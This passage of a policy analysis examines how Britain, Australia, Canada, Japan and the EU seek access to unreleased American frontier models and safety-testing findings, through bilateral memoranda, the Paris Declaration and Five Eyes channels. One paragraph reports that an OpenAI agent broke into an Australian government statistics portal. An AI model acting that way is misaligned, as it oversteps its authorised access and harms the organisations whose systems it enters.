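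Neither summary includes a promise to give Australia models to test or AISI's unpublished results on particular models. AISI gets those results under its arrangements with the companies and may not be free to share them. The 2024 memorandum between Britain and the United States at least acknowledged this problem by making all sharing subject to contracts.

Australia was still setting up its AI Safety Institute when the ministers signed, although Australian staff had already run hacking tests for the Network in 2025. Because a new institute needs experienced staff, staff exchanges may at first be more useful to Australia than any single finding, if the two institutes arrange them.

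### The middle powers

Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said on 28 April that Britain would work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada, fellow "middle powers", the politicians' term for countries that have some weight in AI but cannot match the United States or China. She said many other countries wanted to learn from AISI because of its evaluation of Mythos, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She also said the cooperation should not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States. She did not announce a signed agreement.

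Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had a more ambitious idea, which Bergen and Nussbaum describe in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*. Britain, Canada and European countries would join South Korea and Japan in a coalition to share computing resources and use their companies' place in the technology supply chain as leverage. This would give them something to trade for access, but it would not in itself give them any information about an American model.

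In September Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, proposed a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release. Carney had suggested basing it on the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. A board with only those powers could not examine unreleased models unless companies provided them. Solomon seems to have recognized this, since he said that reliable AI would require "global regulation" of testing. He discussed the board with his counterparts in the G7, which includes the United States, on the same day that Trump repeated his opposition to regulation at the United Nations. According to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, the board had not yet launched.

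Norway and Finland led a separate statement by 20 countries and the EU that called for measures to control frontier models. This was presumably the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Carney signed that month. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes Britain as "noticeably absent". The government was then negotiating with Washington and the companies over AISI's access, which may have made it reluctant to sign, but ministers have not given that as the reason.

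Britain and Canada announced a renewed partnership on 13 October, a day after Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest models. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges on models' capabilities, emerging risks and test methods, but the two governments will only be "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The announcement builds on agreements from 2024 and 2025 and does not mention a new signed text.

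The widest commitment came on 9 November, when President Macron held a remote meeting with leaders and companies. In the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine countries and nine companies agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test tools and results. The signatories include Britain, Canada, France, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, Google, Meta or xAI. Network members Australia, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and the EU are also absent.

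If the signatories keep this promise, a Japanese official could compare British and Canadian results without first working out how each institute ran its tests, which proved difficult in the Network's first exercise. But the declaration leaves companies considerable freedom, because they will support independent evaluation only where appropriate and in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that keeps a model from foreign testers until US agencies have finished testing it could argue that it is following an existing arrangement.

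The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call is too weak (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The French presidency's announcement set no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). At the meeting, Andy Burnham offered AISI's expertise. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, asked for more exchange between countries on assessing risks but wanted each to remain free to supervise models in its own way.

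| Date in 2026 | Arrangement | Status | What it offers on American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April | British cooperation with France, Germany and Canada | Announced | Lessons from AISI's work |
| 25 May | Britain and Australia | Signed | Information and research findings; no promise of access |
| September | Statement by 20 countries and the EU | Joint statement | A call for controls |
| 22 September | Technology stability board | Proposed | Tests before release, if companies or laws allow |
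| 13 October | Britain and Canada, renewed | Announced, on the basis of earlier agreements | Regular exchanges; joint testing "explored" |
| 9 November | Paris Declaration | Signed by nine countries and nine companies | Non-sensitive findings in a public repository |

### Going to the companies directly

Allies can also ask the companies for access, as Britain did. Australia signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April 2026. The published text provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies including Australia's AI Safety Institute, so that both sides understand new capabilities and risks (Australian Government, 2026). It does not mention testing models before release. The parties state that the memorandum has no legal effect and commits neither of them to future arrangements, though they may make separate ones.

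In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it would share its findings on models' capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety evaluations with the Australian institute. Neither promise appears explicitly in the signed memorandum. The two sides may have a fuller private understanding, or the company may have been describing its hopes. Either way, the memorandum did not protect Australia from Lutnick's export order ten weeks later.

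Anthropic also wrote in the announcement that the Australian deal mirrored its arrangements with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan, where "early access and technical information sharing" had helped governments form an independent view. Japan's institute may therefore see some American models before release, but Anthropic did not say which of the three institutes get early access, which get only information, or which models it meant. It is unclear whether South Korea or Canada has comparable terms with an American developer.

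Australia may have had access to at least one restricted model. *Five Eyes Alliance Declares AI Is the Best Way to Combat Increasingly Dangerous AI*, a blog post by the law firm Sydney Criminal Lawyers, claims that the government and a few companies received the predecessor of Mythos 5 about a week before the export order. The claim needs stronger support than a blog post, and the post does not make clear whether the government meant to test the model or use it for defence.

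Australia has since decided that voluntary arrangements are not enough. On 18 June an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal that publishes health insurance statistics. OpenAI told the government in September, and Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained to Sam Altman that this was too slow. Albanese announced a regulator on 10 November that would enforce standards on every frontier company operating in the country, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator*. OpenAI had already apologised for the breach and the delay.

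Australia's proposed rules would require companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents rapidly and publish their safety frameworks. Australia's AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cautions that the government has not produced a draft law, set a start date or defined which models the rules would cover. It could be a long time before the regulator receives any information. Britain is also considering a law on reporting serious AI incidents, and the European Commission already enforces rules on companies that sell models in the EU.

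### The Five Eyes

The security ministers of the five countries met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026. In their communiqué, published by Australia's Department of Home Affairs as *Five Country Ministerial 2026*, they commit to working more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models". They say this is meant to support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security.

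The ministers' promise of timely access is weak for an institute that wants to test models, because it does not specify whether governments or businesses will get the access, or how soon counts as timely. The ministers expect access to come through cooperation with industry and do not commit to admitting one another's testers. They mention neither AISI nor CAISI. In the passage on model features that might call for extra government scrutiny, they say only that they "discussed" these features and exchanged lessons from national exercises in handling an AI crisis.

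The United States was a party to the communiqué, but the commitment evidently did little to restrain other parts of the US government. Within a month of the meeting, AISI had missed Mythos 5.1 and the White House's request to the companies had become public.

Intelligence agencies may exchange more than ministers put in writing. In June, while the export order was in force, the Five Eyes agencies issued a rare joint warning that AI capable of overwhelming governments' and companies' cyber defences was months away. They advised organisations to upgrade old systems, patch software and limit access to critical systems. Scripps News' *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* reports a general judgement with no results for particular models. But the agencies had grounds for that judgement, since US intelligence agencies had early access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and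 Anthropic's staff were working with the NSA, according to The Decoder's report on the Five Eyes warning.

The October announcement by Britain and Canada is firmer evidence of a move in this direction, because it lists "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting" as a way to share information on AI security. The American cyber benchmark is now classified and under the NSA's control, so the NSA's partner agencies are the foreign bodies most likely to receive its results. Canada and Australia might then learn more about American models than they did from the reports published in 2024.

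Intelligence sharing would still be a poor substitute for exchange between institutes. An intelligence report can warn a government that a model is dangerous, but it seldom includes the questions and software needed to repeat the test. It also goes to security agencies, whose staff may be unable to show it to the people who advise hospitals or power companies. Australia apparently received no early warning of the June break-in through this channel. OpenAI had still not told Canberra about it when the ministers met in Sydney, although American agencies may not have known either.

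### What each ally can obtain

| Government | American models before release | Findings from others | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes, through voluntary agreements with companies | CAISI, under the 2024 memorandum; Five Eyes | The White House can ask companies to hold models back |
| Canada and Australia | None confirmed | AISI, by agreement; possibly Five Eyes reports | Little of their own to check the findings against |
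| New Zealand | None confirmed | AISI's publications; possibly Five Eyes reports | Outside the Network |
| Japan | Possibly, from Anthropic | The Network; AISI's publications | Terms unpublished |
| South Korea | Unclear | The Network; AISI's publications | Outside the Five Eyes and the Paris Declaration |
| EU and its members | None confirmed; the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September, after its release | AISI's publications; the Network, for France and the EU | Access to the strongest models came late |

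Britain is far ahead of the other allies. Canada and Australia come next, mostly because of their close ties to Britain. Japan could be better placed than either if Anthropic gives Japan's institute early access to models, but nothing published by December shows what Japan has learned from them. EU members have a law that might one day get them more than Britain can get by asking. France is moving its civil service to a tool based on Mistral's technology, which protects it against losing a service but does not help it find out what American models can do.

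What allies learn about unreleased American models is still mostly second-hand, and no agreement between London and Ottawa can change that. AISI could publish its results on Mythos Preview only because Anthropic gave it access, and the Australian and Canadian agreements pass on what AISI knows. When the White House asked the companies in September to make AISI wait, it was in effect asking them to delay everyone who relies on AISI.

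It is less convincing on other kinds of knowledge. Allied institutes can test Chinese models that anyone can download, as AISI did in July, and American models once they are on sale. Methods can be shared freely between countries. Australia's proposed law would also give it reports of incidents on its territory without help from foreign testers.

Consent also matters less once a finding is public. In June the White House stopped CAISI from publishing, but it did not stop AISI, which described a dangerous tendency of Mythos 5 in detail in October. Allies used to need Washington to publish what it knew, and now they mainly need it to tolerate British testing. They still depend on Washington, but in an easier way, because American officials would have to act to cut off the information.

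But they did so in September. Bradley called AISI's partnership with the US government "very robust", which is hard to reconcile with that episode. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* starts from the opposite view. The think tank wants the British government's new taskforce to build enough leverage to guarantee long-term access to advanced AI by the end of the current parliament. Carney's coalition rests on similar reasoning.

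Allies would need leverage over Washington as well as over the companies. If Australia passes its law and requires an independent evaluation of a model that the Commerce Department has just put under export control, the company could not obey both governments and might withdraw the model from Australia.
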